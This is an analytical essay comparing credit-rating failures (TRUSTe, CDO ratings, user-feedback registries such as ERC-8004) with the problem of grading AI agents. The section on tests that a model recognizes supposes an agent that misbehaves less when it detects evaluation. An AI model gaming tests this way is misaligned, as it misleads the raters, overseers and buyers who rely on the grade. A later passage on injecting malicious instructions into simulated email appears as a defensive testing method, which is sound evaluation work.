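This seems to have happened with TRUSTe, the website privacy seal that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites as a warning. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for threats such as spam and spyware. He reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained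 when he accounted for the sites' popularity and basic type.

Almost 95% of the certified sites were therefore trustworthy by this measure, and nothing suggests that the seal made any site worse. But a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. Given these percentages, untrustworthy sites must have been more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold a seal. Edelman attributes this to certification without much verification, and contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter requirements.

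TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, because a certifier can turn away many bad applicants and still approve a worse-than-average group if its applicants are bad enough. A better objection is that TRUSTe assessed privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for other kinds of harm. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

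An unknown startup selling an agent that handles payments has more to gain from a certificate than a company whose name customers already trust. Many such startups will be careful, and the certificate may be their only way to prove it. But it is evidence of care only to the extent that careless companies find it harder to pass. A certifier's rejection rate doesn't show how much harder it is for them, and neither does the number of security holes it closes before approval. Edelman could measure this difference because SiteAdvisor had tested sites with and without the seal. A similar check on agents would need failure records for the uncertified ones too.

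## Can an agent's risk be measured well enough to grade?

Even if issuers no longer paid for ratings or shopped for favorable ones, raters would still have trouble measuring risk. The top grades for mortgage securities depended on an estimate of how correlated mortgage defaults would be, and a modest error in that estimate could give a security a AAA rating it didn't deserve. Raters of AI agents face several of the same measurement problems, and some that the credit rating agencies never had.

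### How small errors became large ones

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the arithmetic with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if at least one bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and the junior claim fails 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

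The bank can then repeat the process with the junior claim. It combines this claim with an identical one from a second pool of two bonds, then splits the new pool into a senior and a junior claim. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old junior claims fail, which happens 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% of the time. It is safer than any of the four original bonds, although each of the two claims behind it is almost twice as risky as a bond.

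These figures all assume that bonds default independently. Suppose that one year in ten is bad, and that each bond has a 37% chance of default in a bad year and a 7% chance in any other. The average chance of default is still 10%, so an analyst who checked only the average would miss the difference. The correlation between any two bonds is just 0.09, on a scale where 0 means they default independently and 1 means they always default together.

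| Claim | Independent bonds | One bad year in ten | Bonds always default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original senior | 1.0% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Original junior | 19.0% | 18.2% | 10% |
| New senior, made from two juniors | 3.6% | 5.3% | 10% |

The bad years add 0.8 percentage points to the original senior claim's failure rate and 1.7 points to the new one's, although the original's rate rises more in proportion to its starting level. Unlike the original, the new claim also depends on the two pools failing at different times. If the bonds were correlated only within each pool, the new claim would become slightly safer, because the defaults would cluster in fewer pools. Its failure rate rises because of a cause that affects both pools, which an analyst who studied each pool separately would miss.

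Coval and colleagues also simulated something closer to a real deal. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and set the correlation within each pool at 0.20. They cut each pool into three tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and cut that into three as well. Then they changed one assumption at a time. The table leaves out plus and minus signs.

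| Claim | Initial rating | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of a pool | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle tranche of a pool | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle tranche of the CDO | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |

When the default risk rises from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds stay in the BB range, but the CDO's middle tranche falls from AAA to BBB. At 10%, the middle tranche loses half of its expected payoff. The CDO's senior tranche keeps its AAA rating throughout, so repackaging did not make every claim fragile. But the simulation assumes that separate pools share no common risk, whereas every real pool of subprime loans depended on house prices.

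The rating scale left little room for such errors. Fitch estimates that corporate bonds rated AAA default at a rate of 0.02% a year, and those in the lowest investment grade at 0.75%. It divides that narrow range into ten grades.

Coval and colleagues also point out that a rating covers how likely a security is to fail, but not in what economic conditions. A company's bond may default because of bad luck that affects nobody else. Pooling averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so a senior tranche fails mainly in a severe slump, when its owner's other investments are probably failing too. A company's bond and a senior tranche could therefore both deserve AAA and still expose their owners to very different risks.

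### Where the agencies' estimates came from

Moody's based its models partly on years in which borrowers had repaid unusually well. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that house prices rose, on average, across the scenarios Moody's simulated, and that its model put little weight on a sharp national fall. Moody's did not change that weight as prices reached record levels. It also relied on the issuer for information about the loans and did not review even a sample, so it could not check how far lending standards had slipped. It did not introduce a model designed for subprime loans until after the housing market had peaked.

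Fitch's model had a similar weakness. In March 2007, an analyst at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen if house prices stopped rising. According to First Pacific's chief executive, whom Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% for a long time. In the second case, Fitch said, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

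Some of the people who built these models knew that their data was too favorable. Roger Stein, who led the group at Moody's that developed the subprime model, described it in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*. He said a model could do without expert adjustment only if its data was plentiful and covered several economic cycles, the model was complete, and the world would not change. He did not think Moody's believed any of these conditions held for subprime loans. Its analysts considered the losses implied by past data too low, so Moody's raised them. To set the protection for a AAA tranche, it ran the loans through 1,250 economic scenarios and more than doubled the loss from the worst one.

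Nobody could tell whether doubling was enough, although it sounds cautious, and Stein was defending his own work. The model had to, in his words, "contemplate events for which there is no data", so Moody's relied on its analysts' opinions. More history might not have solved the problem. Stein said that even after Moody's added data from the crisis, past data alone did not produce large enough losses.

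### Grades more generous than the model

Expert judgment also moved ratings in the other direction. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one rating agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's main model. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than the model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA-rated CDOs met only its AA standard. After accounting for both the larger tranches and the lower standard, the average AAA tranche had the protection the agency required for BBB.

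An adjustment is not necessarily a mistake, because an analyst may know something that the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang could not easily explain these adjustments by the factors that might have justified them. The largest adjustments went to the CDOs for which the model supported the least AAA debt, and CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades.

Some of the apparent failure to measure CDO risk may have come from not using better estimates that another department of the agency already had. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the agency's division that rated new CDOs with the department that monitored them afterward. The two had different financial incentives, and the division that rated new deals used more favorable assumptions. The CDOs given the most favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded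 later.

A rater of AI agents could guard against this by publishing its formula's result next to its final grade, so buyers could see every adjustment. That would not help if the formula's inputs were wrong.

### Agents that share a model

A grade for one agent doesn't depend on correlation the way a CDO's rating does, but correlation matters when someone relies on several agents, such as a worker and a reviewer. Suppose the worker makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and the reviewer overlooks 10% of mistakes. If the mistakes the reviewer overlooks are unrelated to those the worker tends to make, a mistake gets through in 1% of tasks. If they are exactly the mistakes the worker makes, one gets through in 10% of tasks. These are the same numbers as for the senior claim on two bonds.

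Most agents run on a language model from one of a few developers, so they may well share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

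Models from the same developer or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even with different developers and architectures. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes will be the same across models.

Models that seem independent can also make nearly the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A company would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other.

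The study is limited as evidence about agents. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random guessing implies. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Answering a question is also a simpler task than booking a flight or changing a database. The 60% figure is a reason to test agents for shared failures, but it isn't an estimate of how often agents fail together.

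Shared models also affect raters, because a rater that uses an AI judge will pass a wrong answer if the judge would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. AgentAudit's rankings could therefore partly reflect how closely each model resembled its judge. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers.

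An agent's score, like a bond's rating, does not show whether failures will happen together. Two agents might each fail, on average, once in a thousand tasks. One makes occasional random errors, while the other works perfectly until an attacker finds a flaw in its base model, and then fails for every customer on the same day. An insurer covering many customers would charge very different premiums for the two, even though their failure rates are the same. A rater could at least name the base model beside the grade, so that buyers would know which of their agents might fail together.

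### Tests that a model recognizes

Unlike a mortgage, a language model may perform differently when it is being rated than in ordinary use, because models can sometimes recognize a test.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks and unrecognized tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, a rater will measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. A thousand more tests of the same kind would make the rater more confident in 1.4%, even though the agent's rate in ordinary use is 5%. A second agent that misbehaves 3% of the time and never recognizes a test would get a worse grade, although it is safer to use.

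An earlier draft of the CDO study, Griffin and Tang (2009), describes the closest parallel in finance. Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew what rating a deal would probably get before they asked for one. A vendor that knows a rater's test prompts can likewise prepare its agent for them. Keeping the prompts secret protects against this, but it protects less against a model that recognizes tests in general, since an artificial situation may be enough to reveal the test. To assess such a model, a rater needs realistic tests or, better, records of how the agent behaved with actual customers, such as those AIUC-1's auditors can see.

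### Grades for a version that no longer exists

An agent can change while its grade stays the same. Its vendor may switch to another model, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to a new tool. The model's supplier may also update the model without the vendor doing anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers companies that develop the most advanced AI, warns that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

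Frequent tests shorten this period but do not remove it. Suppose an assessor tests an agent every 13 weeks, and the vendor updates the agent six weeks after a test. Customers then use an untested version for seven weeks. Hood's draft protocol limits the age of a score, but that would not help, because an issuer could sign a new score every 30 seconds from months-old test results.

An update can make an agent more dangerous by making it more capable. Nag and colleagues call an agent "safe by incompetence" if it avoids a harmful action only because it fails to understand the task, and they warn against treating this as security. Suppose an agent can't follow an attacker's instructions in March. A rater that records only whether harm occurred would give it a good grade, but the agent may be able to follow the same instructions in June, after its vendor switches to a better model.

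Credit rating agencies had a milder version of this problem. As Griffin and Tang's draft describes, they often rated a CDO before its manager had bought all the assets, using projections of what it would contain. But once the assets were in place, the loans behind them could not change their own terms.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's management, with new reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. This is sensible but expensive. AIUC-1 certification takes weeks, so if a certificate lapsed with every update, a vendor could release another update before it finished renewing. A rater will have to decide which changes are small enough to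 ignore, and vendors will want it to ignore many of them.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Companies increasingly use agents in groups, and a group can fail even if every member has passed its own test. Suppose one agent summarizes invoices and another pays them. The first has been told to keep summaries short, so it leaves out a line saying that payment is due only after delivery. The second, working from the summary, pays at once. The first agent might well pass a test of summaries, and the second would pass a test of payments because it followed its input exactly.

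Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean testing one component and treating the result as a judgment of the whole system. They are writing about the most advanced developers, but the point also applies to any company that buys two certified agents and connects them.

Kim and colleagues provide an example from hiring, though the models in it do not communicate. They simulated firms that used language models to rank the same applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models may have been right to reject them. But testing any one model would show only that it rejected three quarters of applicants, as intended, and not that other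 models rejected many of the same people.

No rater could test every combination of agents in advance. The roughly 100 agents in Adversa's ranking can form about 4,950 pairs, not counting groups of three or the order in which the agents work. A rating agency could examine the list of securities inside a CDO, but the rater of a single agent usually doesn't know which other agents a customer will connect it to. The customer does know, so this testing has to happen after the purchase, or at least with the customer's help.

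### Defining and counting failures

A bond's contract gives the date and amount of every payment, so two analysts will rarely disagree about whether its issuer has defaulted. This allowed Fitch to use past defaults to estimate a default rate for each grade. For corporate bonds, its estimated ten-year rates are 0.19% for AAA, 3.74% for BBB and 27.67% for B.

AI agents have no agreed equivalent of default. An agent might leak a password, buy the wrong ticket or give a correct answer after an unnecessary search, and raters do not agree on which of these count as failures or how serious each one is. Without a shared definition, nobody can collect the records needed to show whether agents graded A fail less often than those graded C. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that AgentAudit's weights, including those for different kinds of attack, have not yet been calibrated against evidence. Calibrating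 them would require knowing how much harm each kind of failure has caused. For now the weights are opinions, like the final adjustments to Moody's subprime model.

Failures are easier to define and count for narrow tasks. If an agent pays invoices, a payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong recipient is close to a default, and the company could count these errors from its accounts. A rater could define failure for that task, publish the definition and later compare its grades with the results. A comparable definition is much harder to imagine for a general assistant that both writes code and plans vacations.

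Raters of agents have a great advantage over the credit rating agencies because they can run experiments. A rater can place an agent in a simulated bank, hide a malicious instruction in an email, record what the agent does and repeat the test on the next version. AgentAudit's simulated settings include banking, email and payments, and the software hides the correct answers from the agent. The credit rating agencies could not make house prices fall in 2005 to see which AAA securities would survive. They had to infer correlation from a few decades in which house prices mostly rose, whereas a rater of agents could measure it directly by running the same attack on agents built on different models and counting how many fail at once.

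Cheap tests can therefore make up for some of the missing history. They are most useful for common failures that a rater can describe in advance and check automatically, because repeating a test enough times shows how often the failure occurs in one version of an agent. They are less useful for rare disasters and for attacks that nobody has thought of. Moody's ran each pool of subprime loans through 1,250 scenarios, but none was severe enough, even after Moody's had doubled the worst.

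Coval and colleagues suggest that rating agencies treat their own assumptions as uncertain, and they accept that far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA. A rater of AI agents that did the same would reserve its top grade for a named version of an agent doing work that someone can check. It would also have to tell most vendors applying for that grade that it did not know enough to award it.

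## Do scores built from user feedback avoid the problem?

If an AI agent's customers reported on its work in a public register, buyers might not need a paid rater. The agent's maker would have no fee to withhold and no way to suppress a bad report. The reports would describe real jobs instead of tests that the agent might recognize, and customers would file new reports after every update.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is an attempt to build such a register. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can edit it.

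### What ERC-8004 records

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, who may be people or other agents. The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks, for example from someone who reruns a job and would lose a deposit for a false report. The identity and reputation registries have operated on Ethereum since January 2026.

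Each piece of feedback is a number with up to two labels for what it measures. The reviewer may add a link to details such as proof of payment. Anyone except the agent's owner and operators can leave feedback. They don't have to register or show that they used the agent.

The contract, the program that runs the registry, does not compute an official score. It can average the feedback, but whoever requests the average must choose which reviewers to include. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, traces the decision not to have an official score to an early discussion in which people argued that a single official number would encourage monopoly and gaming. De Rossi and colleagues expected separate scoring services, auditor networks and insurance pools to interpret the feedback.

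### Mostly empty registrations

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

Few of the registrations led to a working agent. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. The share with a working agent may be even lower, because Xiong and colleagues counted declared services, whether or not they worked. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations.

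Some empty registrations are harmless, since a platform may reserve identities in bulk and hand them out later. But the size of the register is a poor measure of how many agents are in use. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study of Ethereum by OB-David, found that about 95% of agents had no reviewer by June 9. Readers replied that agents do much of their work outside the blockchain, so an agent without reviews may still have customers.

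### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average of this feedback must meet before a buyer can trust it, and the average met none of them.

An average is meaningful only if all its ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers used the number to record ratings out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. An agent with ratings of 80 and 90 and a revenue record of 1,600 would average 590. Averaging only entries with the same label does not always help, because some reviewers who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others apparently out of 100.

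A few false ratings must not be able to move the score far. The contract accepts such large numbers that one extreme rating can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but each rating would still count heavily because most agents have so few. Even with the cap, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90.

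For scores built from user feedback to work, each rating must come from a real transaction. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents usually accept there. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service.

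Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than the manipulator can gain. The median cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 was under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two blockchains. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the manipulation there. These sums are tiny, and past income doesn't measure how much a cheat could steal. But a fake rating would cost no more if the agent handled thousands of dollars.

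A company that shops for credit ratings has to find an agency willing to give it a good one, but a vendor under ERC-8004 can review its own agent from other accounts. The standard bars only the accounts listed as the agent's owner or operators from rating it.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

To find out how often this happened, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money. If several accounts led back to the same original funder, they flagged those reviewers as probably coordinated. They then recalculated each agent's average without any feedback from flagged reviewers.

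| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Removing the flagged reviewers also removed most ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Ethereum looks better overall, but flagged feedback there affected 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, which are the ones a buyer might hire. Among those agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews had raised average scores by a median of 15.9 points.

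Xiong and colleagues give no error rate for this method. It could wrongly link strangers who share a first funder only because they bought their first digital coins from the same exchange. It would also miss fake reviewers whose money came from unrelated sources, and it excluded accounts first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. On Base, one operator had funded 80 reviewers through such a contract, and each gave ten agents a score of 100.

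The reviewers' behavior supports the claim that many of them were coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one original funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, and 73% of those reviews gave a score of 70.

The operators of these accounts may not all have meant to deceive. A vendor faking feedback would probably choose a score higher than 70, and on BNB Smart Chain, the flagged feedback lowered the typical agent's average among agents that also had other feedback. Some of the accounts may belong to automated services that check many agents. Their reports could be honest, but an average would count 20 accounts under one operator as 20 opinions instead of one.

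Comparing agents that had feedback on two blockchains makes it unnecessary to determine which reviewers are fake. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all of them averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while on Base they ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. At least one set must therefore be a poor measure of the agents' overall quality. A vendor could also quote whichever score was higher, so ratings shopping is possible even without paid raters.

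### What the designers expected

These results are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on ERC-8004's raw averages than for the standard itself. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site warned that fake accounts could inflate an agent's reputation. It also expressed the hope that others would build systems to rate reviewers, so that users could ignore the unreliable ones.

The standard's designers, De Rossi and colleagues, also never meant feedback to be enough for every task. They wanted protection to increase with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis, and intended the validation registry for work that needed stronger checks. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in use on the three blockchains, so their study tested the standard without the part intended for high-stakes work. According to Singh, the developers withdrew the registry for rework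 and had not restored it to the official release by September 2026.

A system that decides which reviewers count is itself a rater. It would need funding, and if the agents' makers provided it, the system would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by issuers. Public feedback would still help, because anyone could check the system's calculations and a rival could publish a different score from the same records.

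The earlier draft required reviewers to get the agent's permission, which the agent would give when it accepted a job. The working version dropped this rule. In the forum discussion *ERC-8004*, critics had argued that the rule would discourage feedback without stopping fakes, since a dishonest agent could authorize its own fake customers. The rule would also have given agents some control over who rated them.

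A score can show how often an agent succeeds without predicting any single job, just as a bond rating can describe a group of bonds without identifying which will default. Another participant in that discussion therefore went too far in doubting that ratings could work at all on the grounds that an agent given the same task twice will often produce different results. A score does become misleading when the agent changes or its owner sells it. An ERC-8004 identity is transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good reputation without having earned it.

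### Limiting the loss instead of improving the score

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much money honest agents can lose to fake ones, so that less depends on whether a score is right.

In AgentValve, each agent trusts certain other agents up to a fixed amount of money. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the payer to the recipient and every link is large enough to cover the payment. Suppose agent A trusts B with up to $10, and B trusts C with up to $4. A can pay C up to $4, and the trust used for the payment is unavailable for other payments until A reports on the job or a deadline passes. If A is satisfied, that trust becomes available again, and A gains a direct link to C equal to the payment. If A is dissatisfied, that trust is permanently lost.

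Fake reviews do not help a cheat much in this system. If honest agents have extended $20 in trust to a group of fake accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time. Adding thousands of accounts that praise one another creates no new trust from honest agents. When Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible losses stayed within the limit. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a common payment.

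The limit depends on a set of starting agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and whoever chooses them has some of the power of a rater. A new seller can get its first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount it may receive at a time, such as $50 for permission to receive $50. The fee makes fake sellers expensive to create, but honest newcomers pay it too. A dishonest seller could also do good work until customers trusted it with larger sums, and then stop delivering.

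AgentValve limits only the payment, which may be a small part of the harm. A company that pays an agent $5 to tidy a database could lose all its data. The system would also let a buyer pay a trusted but mediocre agent without showing that a better one was available.

### What credit bureaus have that open feedback lacks

Credit bureaus also build scores from reports by the parties that dealt with the person being scored, which makes them the most encouraging precedent for user feedback. Hood cites them in his AGTP-TRUST draft. But their reports come from lenders the bureau can identify and concern real accounts, so a borrower cannot improve the record by inventing satisfied lenders. Each account also has an agreed payment and a due date, so whether the borrower paid on time is largely a matter of fact.

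Lenders also routinely report both the accounts that go well and those that go badly. Reviews come only from customers who choose to write them, who may be unusually pleased or angry. Bureau records still contain mistakes, and they contain little information about people who have never borrowed. But a bureau can usually ask the lender to check a disputed entry, while nobody can check a disputed review with an anonymous account that wrote ten reviews and then disappeared.

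User feedback on agents would need several of the same features before it could inform a buyer. The most important is a confirmed transaction between the reviewer and the agent. Singh recommends relying on reviews that include proof of payment, but the contract does not check the proof. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the reviews that claimed to include proof, the same share as reviews with no evidence. Someone has to confirm that the payment reached that agent before the review appeared. Even then, a vendor could pay its own agent and get most of the money back, so the register also needs to limit the influence of accounts under common control.

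Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed unit and range for each label, and a median or similar measure in place of the plain average. A median can withstand false ratings until they make up about half of the total. On two of the three blockchains, flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the feedback, so changing the formula would achieve little there unless those reviewers were dealt with first.

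A useful record would also include the version of the agent that did the job and the type of work. The reputation cards that Chishti and colleagues propose include the type of work. A marketplace that handled the payments could record the outcome of every job, including those nobody reviewed, much as a lender reports every account.

With these features, feedback could become good evidence about failures that customers notice, such as late work or a wrong charge. It would remain poor evidence about security. A lender knows when a payment is missing, but a customer may not know that an agent has leaked a password and may still rate it highly.

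## What a letter grade tells the person who reads it

Readers have to interpret a letter grade even if the rater is honest, charges the rated company nothing and measures risk as well as anyone can. Corporate bond ratings are the best evidence of how much a grade tells them, because agencies have compared decades of these ratings with the defaults that followed.

### How well letters rank companies

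S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the share of companies that defaulted after receiving each rating, averaged over 1981 to 2024. The last column shows how much the one-year rate varied between calendar years.

| Rating | Defaulted within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Lowest and highest one-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% | 0% and 0% |
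| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% | 0% and 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% | 0% and 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% | 0% and 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% | 0% and 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% | 0.25% and 13.84% |
| CCC and below | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% | 0% and 49.46% |

Companies with lower ratings defaulted more often, except that AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over the longer periods. Both rates are very low, and S&P attributes such reversals to small samples. Speculative-grade companies received 41.2% of the ratings and accounted for 96.9% of the defaults within a year. S&P calculates a Gini ratio, which would be zero if the ratings had little predictive value and 100% if they ranked every company perfectly. It averages 82.9% over one year and 71.7% over five.

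The pattern has continued. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) reports from S&P's next edition that no company defaulted in 2025 while rated investment grade. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, found that its speculative-grade ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of its investment-grade ratings.

So a reader can learn a lot from two companies' ratings about which is more likely to default, but much less about how likely either one is to default. Only 0.25% of companies rated B defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009. Over ten years, 3.8% of American companies rated BBB defaulted, compared with 1.4% of European ones. S&P does not promise a particular default rate. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA only as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments.

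The steps between letters are also uneven. Moving from AA to A adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the five-year default rate, while moving from BB to B adds almost ten points. Someone who assumes the steps are roughly equal, as with school marks, will worry too much about the first and too little about the second.

A default rate also doesn't show how much money investors lose. Sheridan describes an Australian lender, AxsessToday, that defaulted in 2018. Holders of its secured bonds got all their capital back, while holders of its unsecured bonds got about 34%. AxsessToday had no rating, but a default rate would have counted both outcomes the same way.

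### The same letter on a different product

Before the crisis, the agencies' own records showed that the same letter grade could carry a much higher risk of default on a CDO than on a corporate bond. Moody's found that 2.2% of corporate bonds rated Baa, its lowest investment grade, defaulted within five years, based on data from 1983 to 2005. For CDOs with the same grade, the rate was 24%, based on data from 1993 to 2005. The difference in periods is hardly enough to explain an elevenfold gap.

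The Review of Finance summarizes a later, broader comparison by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund, who used Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The accuracy ratio in the table measures how well the whole rating scale separated bonds that defaulted from those that did not, so a higher figure is better.

| Type of bond | Share of A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
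| Municipal (sample only) | 0.00% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

The 2007–2010 crisis explains part of the difference between types of bond, since structured finance had grown fastest just before it. But the differences in later upgrades and downgrades remained after Cornaggia and colleagues controlled for each bond's issue date, size, interest rate and maturity. They suspect that issuers' fees caused the bias, because the most generous ratings went to whatever type of bond was earning the agencies the most.

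Even a AAA rating has meant different default rates for different kinds of debt. According to S&P Global, 3.49% of AAA structured finance securities have defaulted within five years, about ten times the rate for AAA companies. Among companies, a five-year default rate of 3.49% falls between the rates for BB+ and BB, both junk ratings.

Investors can also overestimate risk by assuming that a grade means the same thing for every product. The LSTA, a trade group for the loan market, reports that 0.47% of BBB notes from collateralized loan obligations, which pool loans to companies, had defaulted, compared with 5.06% of BBB corporate bonds. The LSTA represents people who sell these products, but its figures fit the wider finding that the same letter can mean different levels of risk for different products.

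One reason for the difference, Coffee (2008) told the Senate Banking Committee, is that company ratings rest largely on public data such as audited accounts, not on an issuer's unchecked figures.

The agencies encouraged people to compare letters across products. S&P's president told Congress in 2011 that it had always had "one scale", and a managing director of Moody's called ratings a "common language of credit". Mandel (2020) makes a more modest claim in defense of the agencies in *Credit Rating Agencies: Sending a Clear Signal*, arguing that since nobody can predict the economy, it is reasonable to expect agencies only to rank bonds within a sector. By that standard, even the mortgage ratings worked to some extent. Mandel found that among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years.

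Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, found that deals built from riskier mortgages had a smaller share of highly rated securities, but that rating standards fell near the peak of the market. Ratings could therefore help an investor choose between two mortgage securities issued in the same month, but could badly mislead one who compared a mortgage security with a company's bond or with a mortgage security issued three years earlier.

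Buyers of AI agents will want to make these comparisons. A buyer could easily assume that an A from RiskRubric means the same chance of harm for a program that looks up train times as for an agent that moves money. The Cloud Security Alliance plans to adjust the formula for each type of system, but the letters would be equivalent only if A-graded systems of each type later failed about equally often, which the Alliance would need to check.

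### Buyers who looked past the letter

A misleading grade does less harm if its readers investigate for themselves. In a 2009 study, *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, Manuel Adelino tested whether buyers of mortgage securities had done so. Buyers demand a higher yield on securities they doubt, so if they knew something the rating didn't reflect, securities with higher initial yields should have failed more often than others with the same rating. Adelino found this pattern among securities rated below AAA, but not among those rated AAA.

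AAA buyers probably saw little reason to pay for their own analysis, since the rating was supposed to make it unnecessary. Buyers of lower tranches expected to take losses sooner, so they had more reason to do their own. It is hard to believe that AAA securities were too alike for analysis to tell them apart, given how differently those from the same year turned out.

The prices that buyers of lower-rated securities paid helped to show which securities were worse than others, but that does not mean the buyers foresaw how many would fail.

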